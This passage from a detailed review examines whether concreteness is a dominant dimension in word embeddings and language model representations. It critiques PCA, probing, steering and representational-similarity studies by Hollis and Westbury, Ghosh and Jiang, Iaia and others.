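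They conclude that the skip-gram model organises meaning mainly by affect, or emotional quality, but the bottom row of the table, which is not part of their analysis, suggests otherwise. It gives the share of each variable's variation that the eight components together account for, which is 66% for concreteness, 43% for valence and 12% for arousal. Because the components are uncorrelated, this share is the sum of the squared correlations in the column. Concreteness is also spread over more than one component. The best weighted combination of the first two correlates with it at √(0.39² + 0.64²) = 0.75, more than either does alone. The first component is therefore not concreteness itself, but the top components together account for more of the variation in concreteness than in any other variable they tested.

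Hollis and Westbury answer that judgments of concreteness are themselves affective. Earlier work by Westbury and others found that emotional measures account for much of the variation in how easily people can picture a word, and estimates of that ease correlate with concreteness at 0.77. The second component also correlates with arousal, valence and dominance, but only weakly. Its correlation with arousal is 0.27, which means the two share about 7% of their variation, compared with 41% for the component and concreteness.

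The words at the ends of the second component support Hollis and Westbury better than the correlations do. The abstract end has *cynical*, *pathetic*, *arrogant*, *laughable* and *clueless*, and the concrete end has *rotor*, *compressor*, *duct*, *infuser* and *tubing*. The abstract words are all unflattering judgments of people or their conduct, rather than concepts like *justice* or *equality*. They are also all adjectives, while the concrete words are all nouns. The first component has verbs at one end (*implement*, *evaluate*, *finalize*) and nouns at the other (*cherub*, *hussy*, *senorita*). Nouns are rated more concrete on average than verbs or adjectives, so part of speech could produce some of both correlations. Hollis and Westbury did not include part of speech among their variables, and they warn that a handful of words from each end is a poor guide to a component that orders more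 than ten thousand. Repeating the analysis on nouns alone would show how much of the result depends on part of speech.

Whether a component ranks first or second also means less in these vectors than it would if one direction had far more variance than the rest. The variance is spread so widely that it takes 254 of the 300 components to account for 95% of it. When two components have similar variances, a modest change in the word list can swap or mix them. Still, the order has some connection with how people associate words. Hollis and Westbury used 56,344 word pairs for which other researchers had measured how often people name the second word on hearing the first. Differences along early components predicted these associations better than differences along late ones, although all 300 together reached a correlation of only 0.30.

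Westbury, Yang and Anderson (2024), in *The principal components of meaning, revisited*, returned to the problem with a larger set of embeddings. They inspected the components and devised measures to fit what they saw, rather than starting from standard ratings, and checked these measures on two other sets of embeddings trained on different text. The strong predictors of the early components include verbs in the first and second person, emotional terms, names of places and people, and the personal relevance of abstract and concrete words. Concreteness therefore appears in this account only in combination with personal relevance. Part of the change from the 2016 analysis may come from which words were included. The 2016 analysis required every word to have ratings, and rating lists largely leave out names, so a component for names was very unlikely to appear.

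### The training task can change the first component

*Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* (Musil, 2019) compares Czech word embeddings from four networks trained on different tasks. In the network that translates Czech into English, the first component separates verbs from nouns. In the network that translates English into Czech, it separates adjectives from nouns. In a skip-gram model trained on the same Czech text, part of speech does not appear until the third to fifth components. This counts somewhat against the part-of-speech explanation of Hollis and Westbury's result, if Czech and English behave alike. In a network trained to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative, the first component is valence and the second is intensity.

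A small classifier could predict a word's part of speech from the skip-gram embeddings with 95% accuracy, about the same as from the translation embeddings, but part of speech explains a different share of the variance in each. When Musil trained one of the translation networks three times from different random starting points, the same components appeared each time, so the differences between tasks are unlikely to be due to chance in a single run. He did not test concreteness.

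Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2021) made concreteness the first principal component by changing a language model's training. In *Explainable Semantic Space by Grounding Language to Vision with Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning*, they connected BERT, a transformer trained on text alone, to a network that processes images. They first trained the two networks to give a photograph and its own caption a high similarity score, and mismatched pairs a low one. They then trained them on relations between the objects in a picture, such as an elephant standing in a pond. Finally, they disconnected the image network and ran PCA on the language model's output vectors for 9,197 English words in 100 categories.

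In the original BERT, the first component has no obvious meaning and correlates with human concreteness ratings at only 0.10. The correlation is 0.66 after training on captions and 0.69 after training on object relations. *Ostrich*, *seagull*, *blender* and *broccoli* are near the concrete end, and *displeasure*, *faithful* and *meaningful* are near the abstract end. The correlations are higher for averages over categories of words, at 0.35 for the original BERT, 0.87 after training on captions and 0.80 after training on object relations, because averaging removes the differences between words within a category.

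The later components of the caption-trained model separate human from non-human, scenes from objects, natural from artificial, and indoor from outdoor, and the sixth picks out food. Each of these is a distinction one can see in a photograph. None of the six is good versus bad. As with Musil's film-review network, the components with the most variance correspond closely to what the training rewarded. (Why pictures should favour concrete words in particular is a matter for a later section.)

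The figure of 0.10 for BERT applies only to the first component, and in Hollis and Westbury's vectors concreteness correlated most strongly with the second. BERT's first component may also reflect something other than meaning, such as word frequency. The comparison shows that training on text alone did not make concreteness the first component in BERT, and that training on images did.

The closest comparison for newer models is in *Grounded Concreteness*, where Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) compared two text-only Llama 3.1 models with the Llama 3.2 Vision models built on them. They averaged each word's hidden states at the last layer, reduced the averages to two dimensions and measured the average cosine distance between words with the same rounded concreteness rating. This distance would be about 1 if the words were scattered evenly in every direction. For the most concrete words, it is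 0.76 in the smaller text-only model and 0.66 in its vision counterpart. In both sizes, the distance is lower in the vision model at every level of concreteness.

Roy and colleagues reduced the dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep near neighbours together and does not rank directions by variance, so their maps have no first component. In their figures for the smaller text-only model, words rated about 5 for concreteness are grouped to some extent, but for words rated about 4, which are also concrete, the distance is 0.99, no closer than chance. This looks more like a cluster of very concrete words than an even progression along a single axis from abstract to concrete, although t-SNE can itself break a continuous spread into clusters.

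### The list of items also matters

In *Signal in Noise*, Chu, Srinivasa Desikan and colleagues (2022) studied CharacterBERT, a variant of BERT that builds its vectors from letters, so it can produce one for any string. They gave it 40,000 English words with concreteness ratings, 40,000 random strings of letters and 20,000 invented but pronounceable words such as *flought*. The main axis of their map separates real words from random strings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median position along this axis is 0.75 for real words, 0.50 for invented words and 0.17 for random strings. Concreteness varies along a direction roughly at right angles to this axis.

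They drew the map with UMAP, another method that preserves neighbourhoods instead of ranking variance, and report that their key results hold with other methods too. In this study, concreteness comes after the difference between words and gibberish, but only because the researchers included random strings and invented words. Without these, that axis would have nothing to separate, and concreteness might well move up.

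Running PCA on a narrower list gives a narrower first component. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) applies PCA to a language model's representations of 385 personality traits. The first component, with 37% of the variance, concerns intellectual competence, and the second, with 22%, concerns warmth. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) applies PCA to nine vectors, each averaged over 50 paraphrases of a short emotional story, and finds that the first component separates positive from negative emotion. That direction also separates positive from negative text on a standard sentiment test, with an AUROC of 0.83, so it is useful beyond the nine stories. But the stories were chosen to differ in emotion, so we would expect emotion to account for most of the variance among them.

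CharlesL's list raises a related problem. Half of its 20 topics are concrete, such as *limestone* and *volcano*, and half are abstract, such as *censorship* and *privacy*, so the first component of a PCA on them would probably separate the two groups. A broad vocabulary would be a much harder test of whether concreteness is the first component.

### No direct test on a recent large language model

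The table lists the studies that used PCA. In the last column, "none reported" means the study did not compare its first component with concreteness ratings.

| Study | Model | Items | PCA applied to | First component | Correlation of first component with concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollis and Westbury | word2vec, English | 12,344 words | Word vectors | Word frequency | 0.39 (second component: 0.64) |
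| Musil | Translation network reading Czech | About 25,000 word forms | Word vectors | Verbs against nouns | None reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | BERT | 9,197 words | Output vectors | No clear meaning | 0.10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | BERT after training on captions | 9,197 words | Output vectors | Abstract to concrete | 0.66 |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 301 words | Scores on 28 chosen scales | Good–bad | None reported |
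| Kozlowski and Boutyline | Llama 3 | 360 words, 32 axes | Scores on the axes, and the axes themselves | Good–bad | None reported |

No published study appears to have run PCA on a 2025 or 2026 large language model's vectors for a broad list of words and correlated the components with concreteness ratings. Kozlowski and colleagues come closest in the choice of model, but they analysed positions on selected scales. Ghosh and Jiang studied concreteness in recent models using singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, but they applied it to the differences between concrete and abstract averages at each layer. Each of those differences was already a concreteness contrast, so the strongest direction among them had to be one too.

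The missing experiment would be easy to run. Concreteness ratings exist for about 37,000 English words, and researchers can read every hidden state in models with downloadable weights. A researcher could put all the words into one neutral sentence frame, run PCA at each layer, and repeat the analysis with nouns only. The results should include the share of variance and the correlation with concreteness for each of at least the first ten components.

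## What is found when one searches for a concreteness direction?

Researchers who start from concreteness ratings, instead of running PCA without labels, easily find a concreteness direction. They have found one in static embeddings and in four recent language models. It sorts nouns by concreteness well, and moving a model's hidden states along it changes some of what the model writes. These findings don't show how the direction ranks against others, because a search that starts from concreteness labels can only find concreteness or something correlated with it.

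### A line through static embeddings

Wartena (2022), in *On the Geometry of Concreteness*, looked for a concreteness direction in fastText embeddings of English and German nouns. Of 18,307 English nouns, Wartena classed the 6,345 with concreteness ratings above 4 as concrete and the 5,713 with ratings below 2.7 as abstract. Wartena then computed two vectors from the average of all nouns, one to the average of the concrete nouns and one to the average of the abstract nouns. Their cosine similarity was −0.945 in English and −0.917 in German, where −1 means exactly opposite. Wartena considers this perhaps the most remarkable result of the study, because abstract nouns could have differed from concrete ones in many unrelated ways.

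The cosine of −0.945 is less remarkable than it looks, because both vectors start from the average of all nouns. If every noun belonged to one group or the other, that average would lie on the straight line between the two group averages, and the cosine would be exactly −1 even if the nouns were divided at random. About a third of the nouns belong to neither group, so the cosine can differ from −1, but dividing the nouns at random into three equal groups would still give about −0.5 for any two of them. The −0.945 does show that nouns from the middle of the rating scale also lie, on average, near the middle of the line between the two group averages.

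A noun's cosine similarity with the combined abstract-to-concrete direction correlates with its concreteness rating at 0.85 in English and 0.80 in German. Ordinary regression did slightly better, at 0.89 and 0.84, but its English direction is 52 degrees away from the combined one, so two quite different directions can both track concreteness well. Wartena did not hold out any test words, though with 300 weights and 18,307 English nouns there is little room for overfitting.

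Wartena also ran PCA on the concrete and abstract nouns together, and the first component was close to the combined direction (a cosine of 0.91 in English and 0.93 in German). Part of speech cannot explain this, since all the words are nouns. But the word list left out the middle third of the concreteness scale, which increases the spread along concreteness relative to everything else and so made this result more likely.

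The direction was much less useful for changing a word's meaning. Wartena hoped that adding concreteness to *school* would give the building instead of the institution, much as a change of gender turns *king* into *queen*. The most concrete words lie about 0.2 along the direction, but adding a step of that size to German *Schule* raised its similarity to *Schulgebäude* (school building) only from 0.64 to 0.66. *Passage* moved 0.05 closer to *passageway*, but *replacement* moved 0.07 further from *successor*. Subtracting the same step brought only one of ten English words closer to a word for its abstract sense.

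Wartena concludes that such senses differ in much more than concreteness, and the distances between their vectors support this. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.64 are √(2 − 2 × 0.64) = 0.85 apart, so a step of 0.2 would cover less than a quarter of the distance even if it went straight towards the target.

### Prediction across fourteen embeddings

Flor tested how much the choice of embedding matters. For each of the fourteen sets of embeddings, he fitted a regression to nine tenths of the words, predicted the ratings of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every word had a prediction. The predictions correlated with the ratings by Brysbaert and colleagues at 0.78 to 0.89, with a typical error of 0.47 to 0.63 points on the five-point scale. On two smaller sets of ratings, the correlations were 0.75 to 0.92.

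Numberbatch, which draws on text and a database of common-sense facts, scored best on all three sets of ratings. Two embeddings derived from transformers scored 0.83 and 0.82 on the largest set, below eight of the twelve others. The transformer embeddings covered every word in that set, while some of the older embeddings lacked more than a quarter of the words.

Flor then removed words on which raters disagreed, which raised the scores mostly by making the test easier. When he kept only the 11% of words with the closest agreement, the correlation for Numberbatch rose above 0.95. The improvement disappeared when he trained on the cleaned words and tested on an ordinary selection, and after heavy cleaning the errors grew much larger. Regressions trained on an ordinary selection predicted the cleaned words about as well as regressions trained on cleaned words did, until the cleaning had removed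 about half the list.

One reason is that raters disagree most about words in the middle of the scale, so the cleaned list consists mostly of words near the two ends. Suppose every prediction is off by about 0.5 points. If the ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, the correlation is 0.92. If half of them are 1 and half are 5, it is 0.97, although the predictions are no more accurate. Studies that use only very concrete and very abstract words benefit from the same effect.

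### Asking a model to rate a noun

Ghosh and Jiang searched for a concreteness direction in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma2-9B and GPT-OSS-20B. They collected 25,000 Wikipedia sentences, each with a target noun that people had rated for concreteness. The prompt gave a sentence and asked how concrete its target noun was in that context, on a scale from 1 to 5. They recorded the number the model wrote and trained a probe to predict the human rating from the hidden state at the prompt's last token. A second version of the prompt left out the sentence.

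| Prediction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma2-9B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer, with sentence | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Written answer, noun alone | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Probe, with sentence | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Probe, noun alone | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

All the figures are correlations with the human ratings. People rated the nouns in isolation, and a sentence can give a noun a less concrete sense, so Ghosh and Jiang expected lower correlations when the noun appeared in a sentence. They also tried several prompt wordings and kept the one with the highest correlation. The correlation fell to about 0.80 when the noun was not the last word of the prompt.

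The probe is a network with three hidden layers, so it can combine the numbers in a hidden state in complicated ways. Its success shows that the hidden state contains information about concreteness, but not that this information lies along one direction.

The probe may also have benefited from seeing some of the test nouns in training. Ghosh and Jiang describe the split between training and test data as 80–20 in the main text and as ten-fold in an appendix, but they don't mention keeping all the sentences for one noun on the same side in either place. The 25,000 sentences contain only 15,853 different nouns, with at most 20 sentences for each, so between 39% and 73% of the sentences share their noun with another sentence. When the sentence is left out of the prompt, two prompts about the same noun are identical. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the probe can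 get the second right just by memorizing the answer to the first.

The correlation of 0.98 suggests that the probe had already seen the test nouns. Each human rating averages about 25 answers, and Flor's counts imply that the answers for a typical word have a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the average is uncertain by about 1.2/√25 = 0.24 points. The ratings of different nouns have a standard deviation of 1.01, so even perfect estimates of the nouns' true concreteness would correlate with the published ratings at only about √(1 − 0.24²/1.01²) = 0.97. This limit is rough, but a probe that had not seen the test nouns should fall below it. The models might instead have memorised the published ratings, but this is unlikely because their written answers are too inaccurate.

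### Early layers or late ones?

A better test compares literal and figurative uses of the same noun. Ghosh and Jiang had GPT-5.1 write one sentence of each kind for 600 very concrete nouns. For "roof", one sentence was about a roof damaged in a storm and the other about a roof on employee salaries. Two people checked the sentences, and 500 pairs went into the test. A probe that had only memorized each noun's rating would give both sentences in a pair the same score. The probe predicted higher concreteness for the literal uses from the second layer to the last. A similar test on verbs, such as *grasped* the ball and *grasped* the opportunity, gave a smaller separation.

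Ghosh and Jiang conclude from these results that early layers encode concreteness. For nouns in isolation, this may require very little processing, because static embeddings already predict concreteness ratings well and an early layer needs only to copy information about the noun to the last token. Distinguishing the two roofs also requires some information from the sentence.

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) found a different order when they measured which layers each property is easiest to read from. They trained linear probes for 58 properties of 9,966 words in ten models, including GPT-OSS-20B, and compared them with probes trained on shuffled ratings. They took each word's vector from the word alone, from the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", or from an average over 50 ordinary sentences. With the averaged vectors, word frequency was easiest to read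 in early layers and concreteness in later ones. The final layer was not the best for any property in any model.

The two studies can both be right, since a property may be readable in early layers and more readable in later ones. The result also depends on the choice of vector. Vectors for words in isolation gave sharper, later peaks, while those for words in context stayed at 80% to 90% of their best score through much of the network. Tikhomirova and Wulff's prompts never mention concreteness, so it is readable even when the models aren't asked to rate it.

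### From one difference per layer to one direction

To find a direction, Ghosh and Jiang kept only the two ends of the scale, with 2,256 sentences for concrete nouns (rated 4 or more) and 2,116 for abstract ones (2 or less). At each layer *l* they computed the difference of means

w⁽ˡ⁾ = μ⁽ˡ⁾(concrete) − μ⁽ˡ⁾(abstract),

where each μ is the average hidden state at the last token of the rating prompt. They stacked these vectors as the rows of a matrix W and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the direction v of length 1 that makes the sum over layers of (w⁽ˡ⁾ · v)² as large as possible. This v is their single concreteness direction for the whole model.

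Ghosh and Jiang then scored the 500 pairs by projecting the hidden states onto v. In all four models, the AUROC, here the chance that a random literal use scores higher than a random figurative one, was about 0.90 from the middle layers to the last. It was lower in early layers. They conclude that the models compress concreteness into one direction over successive layers.

The high late scores are good evidence of a usable direction, since v came from different nouns with high and low ratings and still separated two uses of the same noun. The low early scores are weak evidence of compression. Suppose a model has two layers, with a difference of (1, 0) at the first and (0, 10) at the second. The sum is largest for v = (0, 1), along which the first layer's two groups have the same average. The first layer would then seem to lack a concreteness direction, even though it has one along (1, 0).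 Vectors in the residual stream usually grow longer with depth, so late layers will tend to determine v unless the differences are rescaled first. Ghosh and Jiang do not mention rescaling them. Testing each layer with its own w⁽ˡ⁾ would show whether the information becomes more one-dimensional.

As further evidence of compression, Ghosh and Jiang report that using two, three or four directions instead of one lowered the AUROC. But they combined the directions by averaging the projections, which gives an uninformative direction the same weight as an informative one. Singular value decomposition also leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary, so a useful second direction could even be included with the wrong sign. A classifier that learned a weight for each direction would be a fairer comparison.

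These results also do not show that concreteness accounts for the most variance, because the decomposition ignores variation within each group. If both groups have bell-shaped scores with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.90 means that their averages are 1.8 standard deviations apart. If Llama's 4,096-dimensional hidden states had this same spread within each group in every direction, the concreteness direction would account for about 0.04% of the total variance.

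The rating question creates another problem, because at the prompt's last token the late layers are preparing the model's answer, which should be a high number for a literal use and a low one for a figurative use. Part of the direction may therefore represent "answer with a high number", and a question about the size or price of things might produce a similar direction. Comparing the directions from several rating questions would show whether this is so. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the direction also affects what the models write when they aren't asked for a rating.

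### Idioms, metaphors and metonymy

Ghosh and Jiang tested the direction on six existing datasets of figurative language without further training. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the full hidden state for each dataset. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B, and the other three models showed the same pattern.

| Type | Dataset | Single direction | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
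| Idiom | MAGPIE | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| Idiom | EPIE | 0.953 | 0.992 |
| Metaphor | VUA | 0.957 | 0.976 |
| Metaphor | MUNCH | 0.932 | 0.951 |
| Metonymy | ConMeC | 0.602 | 0.626 |
| Metonymy | MetFuse | 0.857 | 0.963 |

For idioms and metaphors, one number per sentence, its position along the concreteness direction, does nearly as well as a trained classifier. However, the classifier was at a disadvantage because it used the last layer, where Tikhomirova and Wulff found word properties harder to read, while the single direction used layer 20 of 32.

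Metonymy refers to something by the name of a related thing, as in "The city attacked the new policy". Ghosh and Jiang say the scores are lower because a metonym still refers to something fairly concrete, in this case the city's people. ConMeC offers little support for this, because the trained classifier also did badly on it. On MetFuse, the trained classifier could distinguish metonyms from literal uses using the hidden states, while the concreteness direction captures only part of the distinction. This is expected if the direction represents concreteness rather than figurative language in general.

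A high score from a single direction should also be compared with the scores of random directions. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, projected hidden states onto random directions and fitted a simple classifier to the resulting number. They did this for eleven tasks, such as distinguishing requests for C++ code from requests for Python. At the best layer for each task, the average accuracy was 85% to 96%, against 50% for guessing. A random direction captures only a small part of the difference between two kinds of prompt, but also only a small part of the variation within each kind, so it can still separate very different prompts.

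Averaged over all layers, the random directions reached only 66% to 68%. The concreteness direction stayed near an AUROC of 0.90 across half the network, so it is probably better than a random direction. However, Ghosh and Jiang did not test random directions on their sentences.

### What steering changed

For the steering test, Ghosh and Jiang asked each model to rewrite a sentence "clearly and naturally" while they added or subtracted 40 times the concreteness direction in one layer's hidden states. Two people judged whether each rewrite was literal or figurative. The table shows how many of 100 sentences changed from one type to the other.

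| Change | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma2-9B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal to figurative, unsteered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Literal to figurative, steered | 12 | 10 | 9 | 15 |
| Figurative to literal, unsteered | 42 | 45 | 52 | 39 |
| Figurative to literal, steered | 71 | 68 | 67 | 75 |

Effect sizes are hard to compare between models, because a push of 40 may be large relative to one model's hidden states and small relative to another's. Stronger pushes towards the figurative end often made the output random.

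Ghosh and Jiang compared steered rewrites only with unsteered ones and report no test with a random direction. Such a control matters because steering in a random direction can also have recognisable effects. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a model's personas, 40% to 72% of random directions, depending on the layer, passed a test for consistent effects on the output. Most of these effects were hard to describe, but a few were changes in tone, for example to "grounded" or "melancholic".

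Ghosh and Jiang later helped run a similar experiment with the missing control, a random direction. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) steered four models in six languages with the difference between the average figurative and average literal examples. In all 24 combinations of model and language, this produced more figurative text than a random direction of the same strength. Qwen3-32B wrote figurative English in 11.6% of cases without steering, 12.3% with a random direction and 25.6% with the figurative one. In Qwen3-8B, the random direction alone produced almost a third of the increase in figurative English.

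These results make it unlikely that a random push explains the 9 to 15 figurative rewrites. They are weaker evidence about steering towards literal language, which Liu and colleagues did not test. The models already turned 39 to 52 of the figurative sentences into literal ones without steering, and a random push might raise that number by disrupting the metaphor.

In the conference poster *Do LLMs Encode Human-Aligned Representations of Semantic Concreteness?*, Yao, Duan and colleagues (2026) switched off the neurons that contributed most to predicting concreteness and measured how well the model's ratings still matched people's. As a control, they also switched off random neurons. In Gemma2-9B, the correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.19 without the selected neurons and to 0.42 without the random ones. In Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.74 to 0.66 and 0.70, respectively. Gemma therefore seems to depend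 heavily on the selected neurons when it rates concreteness, and Qwen only slightly.

A random direction is a weak control in experiments that remove a direction rather than add one. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that removing a concept's own direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66% on average, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. This is expected because, in a space of *d* dimensions, the squared overlap between a random direction and any given one averages only 1/*d*. Directions for other properties, such as sentiment or formality, would be a stronger control.

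Ghosh and Jiang acknowledge that their direction "may also encode other correlated semantic or linguistic factors", and that moving along it may change more than concreteness. Their examples suggest it does. For instance, steering turned "She struggled to push the heavy door open" into a sentence in which the heavy door "battled her attempts to push it open". The rewrite is figurative, but the door is as concrete as before. The people who judged the rewrites were told to consider the whole sentence rather than any particular noun, so the experiment measured how figurative the text became, and only indirectly how abstract.

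## Do people and language models share the concreteness dimension?

People and language models both distinguish concrete words from abstract ones, which partly explains why they agree about which words are similar. Only one experiment appears to have measured how much it explains. Removing concreteness from five models' word vectors lowered the agreement by about a fifth, far more than removing word frequency or spelling did. But the 40 nouns in the experiment varied widely in concreteness, so concreteness probably explains less of the agreement for ordinary vocabulary.

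### Comparing distances instead of vectors

A person's idea of limestone and a model's vector for *limestone* have no units in common. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets around this by comparing distances. A researcher lists how far apart each pair of words is for people, makes the same list for the model, and checks whether both lists put the pairs in the same order. Here is an example with three words and invented numbers:

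| Pair | Distance for people | Distance in the model | Difference in concreteness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *limestone*–*volcano* | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| *limestone*–*justice* | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| *volcano*–*justice* | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.2 |

From closest to furthest, the pairs rank 1, 3, 2 for people and 1, 2, 3 for the model. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. The differences are 0, 1 and 1, so the correlation between people and the model is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The pairs rank 1, 3, 2 on concreteness (last column), so in this example concreteness has a correlation of 1 with people's distances and 0.5 with the model's.

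Models match people's ratings more easily than they match people's patterns of similarity, which RSA compares. In two studies of figurative language, *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' ratings of sentences with people's. Gemma's and Mistral's ratings mostly correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.90, and GPT-4's correlated more strongly. All the models matched people's patterns of similarity much less closely, and less closely than people matched one another's.

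### Forty German nouns

In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models is implicitly driven by a Concreteness Effect*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) applied RSA to concreteness. Forty German speakers saw three nouns at a time and picked the odd one out. The triplets covered all 9,880 combinations of three nouns from a list of 40, so each pair of nouns appeared in 38 triplets. The more often participants picked the third noun in those triplets, the smaller the distance between the pair. The same participants then rated the nouns for concreteness.

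Each model's distance between two nouns came from the cosine similarity of their vectors. The table shows the rank correlation between each model's distances and people's distances over all 780 pairs, and the word properties that the model's distances also tracked.

| Model (German version) | Alignment with people | Properties the model's distances tracked |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.53 | Concreteness, frequency |
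| fastText | 0.51 | Concreteness, frequency |
| BERT large | 0.37 | Concreteness, frequency |
| BERT base | 0.24 | Concreteness, frequency |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | Word length, spelling similarity |

The last column is based on partial correlations, which measure how well distances match one property after accounting for the others. People's distances had a partial correlation of 0.53 with differences in concreteness and no significant partial correlation with frequency, length or spelling. Even with these nouns, concreteness accounts for only about 28% (0.53 squared) of the variation in how people ranked the pairs.

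### Removing concreteness from the vectors

To find out how much of the alignment depends on concreteness, Iaia and colleagues used regression to predict each coordinate of a word's vector from the word's concreteness rating, then subtracted the prediction. If cᵢ is the rating of word i minus the average rating, the new vector is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ − cᵢb,

where b contains one regression weight for each coordinate. What they subtract therefore lies along a single direction, b. If the ratings had only two values, b would point the same way as the difference of means.

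In the earlier four-word example, *limestone* was (2, 1), *volcano* (2, −1), *justice* (−2, 1) and *censorship* (−2, −1). With ratings of 1 for the concrete words and −1 for the abstract ones, b is (2, 0). Subtracting each word's rating times b leaves *limestone* and *justice* both at (0, 1), so their vectors no longer distinguish them.

Removing concreteness from the real vectors lowered their alignment with people by 20.6% on average. Removing frequency, word length or spelling similarity in the same way lowered it by less than 7.6%. Removing concreteness caused the largest drop in all five models. Still, about four fifths of the alignment remained, so people and models must also share much that concreteness ratings do not capture.

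### How much does the drop show?

Frequency, length and spelling were weak comparisons because people's distances did not track them, so removing them from the models could hardly reduce agreement with people. All the nouns also had between five and nine letters, which left little variation in length to remove. The experiment shows that concreteness matters more to this agreement than superficial properties of words. Showing that concreteness is the dominant dimension of meaning would require removing other dimensions, such as valence or whether a noun refers to something alive, and finding that agreement drops less.

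The choice of nouns favoured concreteness. Iaia and colleagues grouped 811 nouns by their fastText vectors, took the group with the widest spread of concreteness, and picked words from its extremes by hand. They used one group so that the nouns would otherwise be similar in meaning, which is a good control when testing whether concreteness has any effect. It's a drawback when measuring the size of that effect, because it increases the differences in concreteness and reduces most others. A participant shown two objects and an abstract idea from the same field can easily pick the idea as the odd one out.

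A simple example shows how much the spread of concreteness can matter. Suppose people and a language model both base squared distances on concreteness and one other property, which is different for each and unrelated to concreteness. If all the properties have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, the two sets of squared distances correlate at 0.5. Making the spread of concreteness 50% larger raises the correlation to 0.84, and halving the original spread lowers it to 0.06.

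The selection of nouns may also have favoured some models over others. The nouns were chosen using automatic estimates of concreteness rather than human ratings, and Iaia and colleagues describe estimates of this kind as predictions from word embeddings. Nouns with extreme estimates are therefore likely to have embeddings far out along a concreteness direction. This could partly explain why word2vec and fastText did best.

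Another reason is that the experiment tested only input embeddings. Word2vec and fastText have nothing else, but BERT and GPT-2 transform these embeddings in later layers. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* instead found the neurons responsible for a concept such as *cat* and compared their activation patterns. These patterns matched human similarity judgments about as well as people matched one another, and much better than word or sentence embeddings did. The low scores for BERT and GPT-2 are therefore weak evidence of how these models represent words in use.

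Concreteness may also become easier to read after the input layer. *Distinguishing concreteness differences in LLM representations* (2026) trained linear probes on contrasts of varying difficulty. Very concrete and very abstract words were already easy to separate in shallow layers. Finer distinctions were easiest to read in the middle layers, and distinctions among abstract words were the hardest to read. A word list with mostly extremes would not show this difference between layers.

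### Why did GPT-2's alignment fall?

It is unclear why removing concreteness lowered GPT-2's alignment with people, since the model's distances did not significantly match concreteness. The match could be real but too weak to reach significance. The alignment was only 0.14 to begin with, so a fall of a fifth would be about 0.03. The removal method may also lower alignment by itself.

Suppose a model gives *limestone*, *volcano*, *justice* and *censorship* the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Every two words are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so the distances don't reflect concreteness. With the same ratings of 1 and −1, the regression still gives b = (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼). After subtraction, *limestone* is still 1.41 from *volcano* but only 1 from *justice*. Concrete words are now closer to abstract words than to each other, which is the opposite of how people group them.

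This happens because a regression with few words and many coordinates always finds some relation to the ratings by chance, and subtracting that relation pushes the distances below chance. The effect is smaller with 40 words than with four, and a strong penalty on the regression weights would reduce it further. Removing frequency or length also distorts the distances, but people ignore those properties, so the distortion would barely affect alignment and the comparison would not reveal the problem. A better check would be to assign the vectors to the nouns at random before removing concreteness, because any average drop in alignment would then come from the method.

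### Larger vocabularies and newer models

Asking about every triplet limits the number of words a study can include, since 80 nouns would need 82,160 triplets. Larger studies use a sample of triplets, but the best-known ones include only concrete nouns. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes work by Du and colleagues, who analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments on 1,854 objects and built separate 66-dimensional spaces for people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision. The models' dimensions were easy to interpret, with some representing categories such as animals and others representing visual features such as fine-grained patterns. Both models' spaces aligned strongly with the human one.

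Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 models with people on 128 of those objects. Models trained to follow instructions matched people better, while the number of parameters made little difference. The researchers estimate that describing people's similarity judgments takes about 30 dimensions, even though all the words are concrete. They repeated the analysis on 213 emotion words, all abstract. Because neither list mixes concrete and abstract words, neither can show how much concreteness contributes to agreement across a whole vocabulary. No published study appears to have repeated the removal experiment on human similarity judgments with a broad word list or a recent model.

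Other studies compare people with newer models on many properties at once. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had 20 people and five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3, rate 766 Mandarin nouns and verbs on ten properties, such as perception, space, emotion and causality. The words came from stories that one person told and 22 others heard while magnetoencephalography (MEG) recorded the magnetic fields of their brains. Both sets of ratings helped explain how the listeners' brain activity followed the speaker's. Several properties contributed, rather than one overall signal. Models and people differed most on animacy, emotion and socialness.

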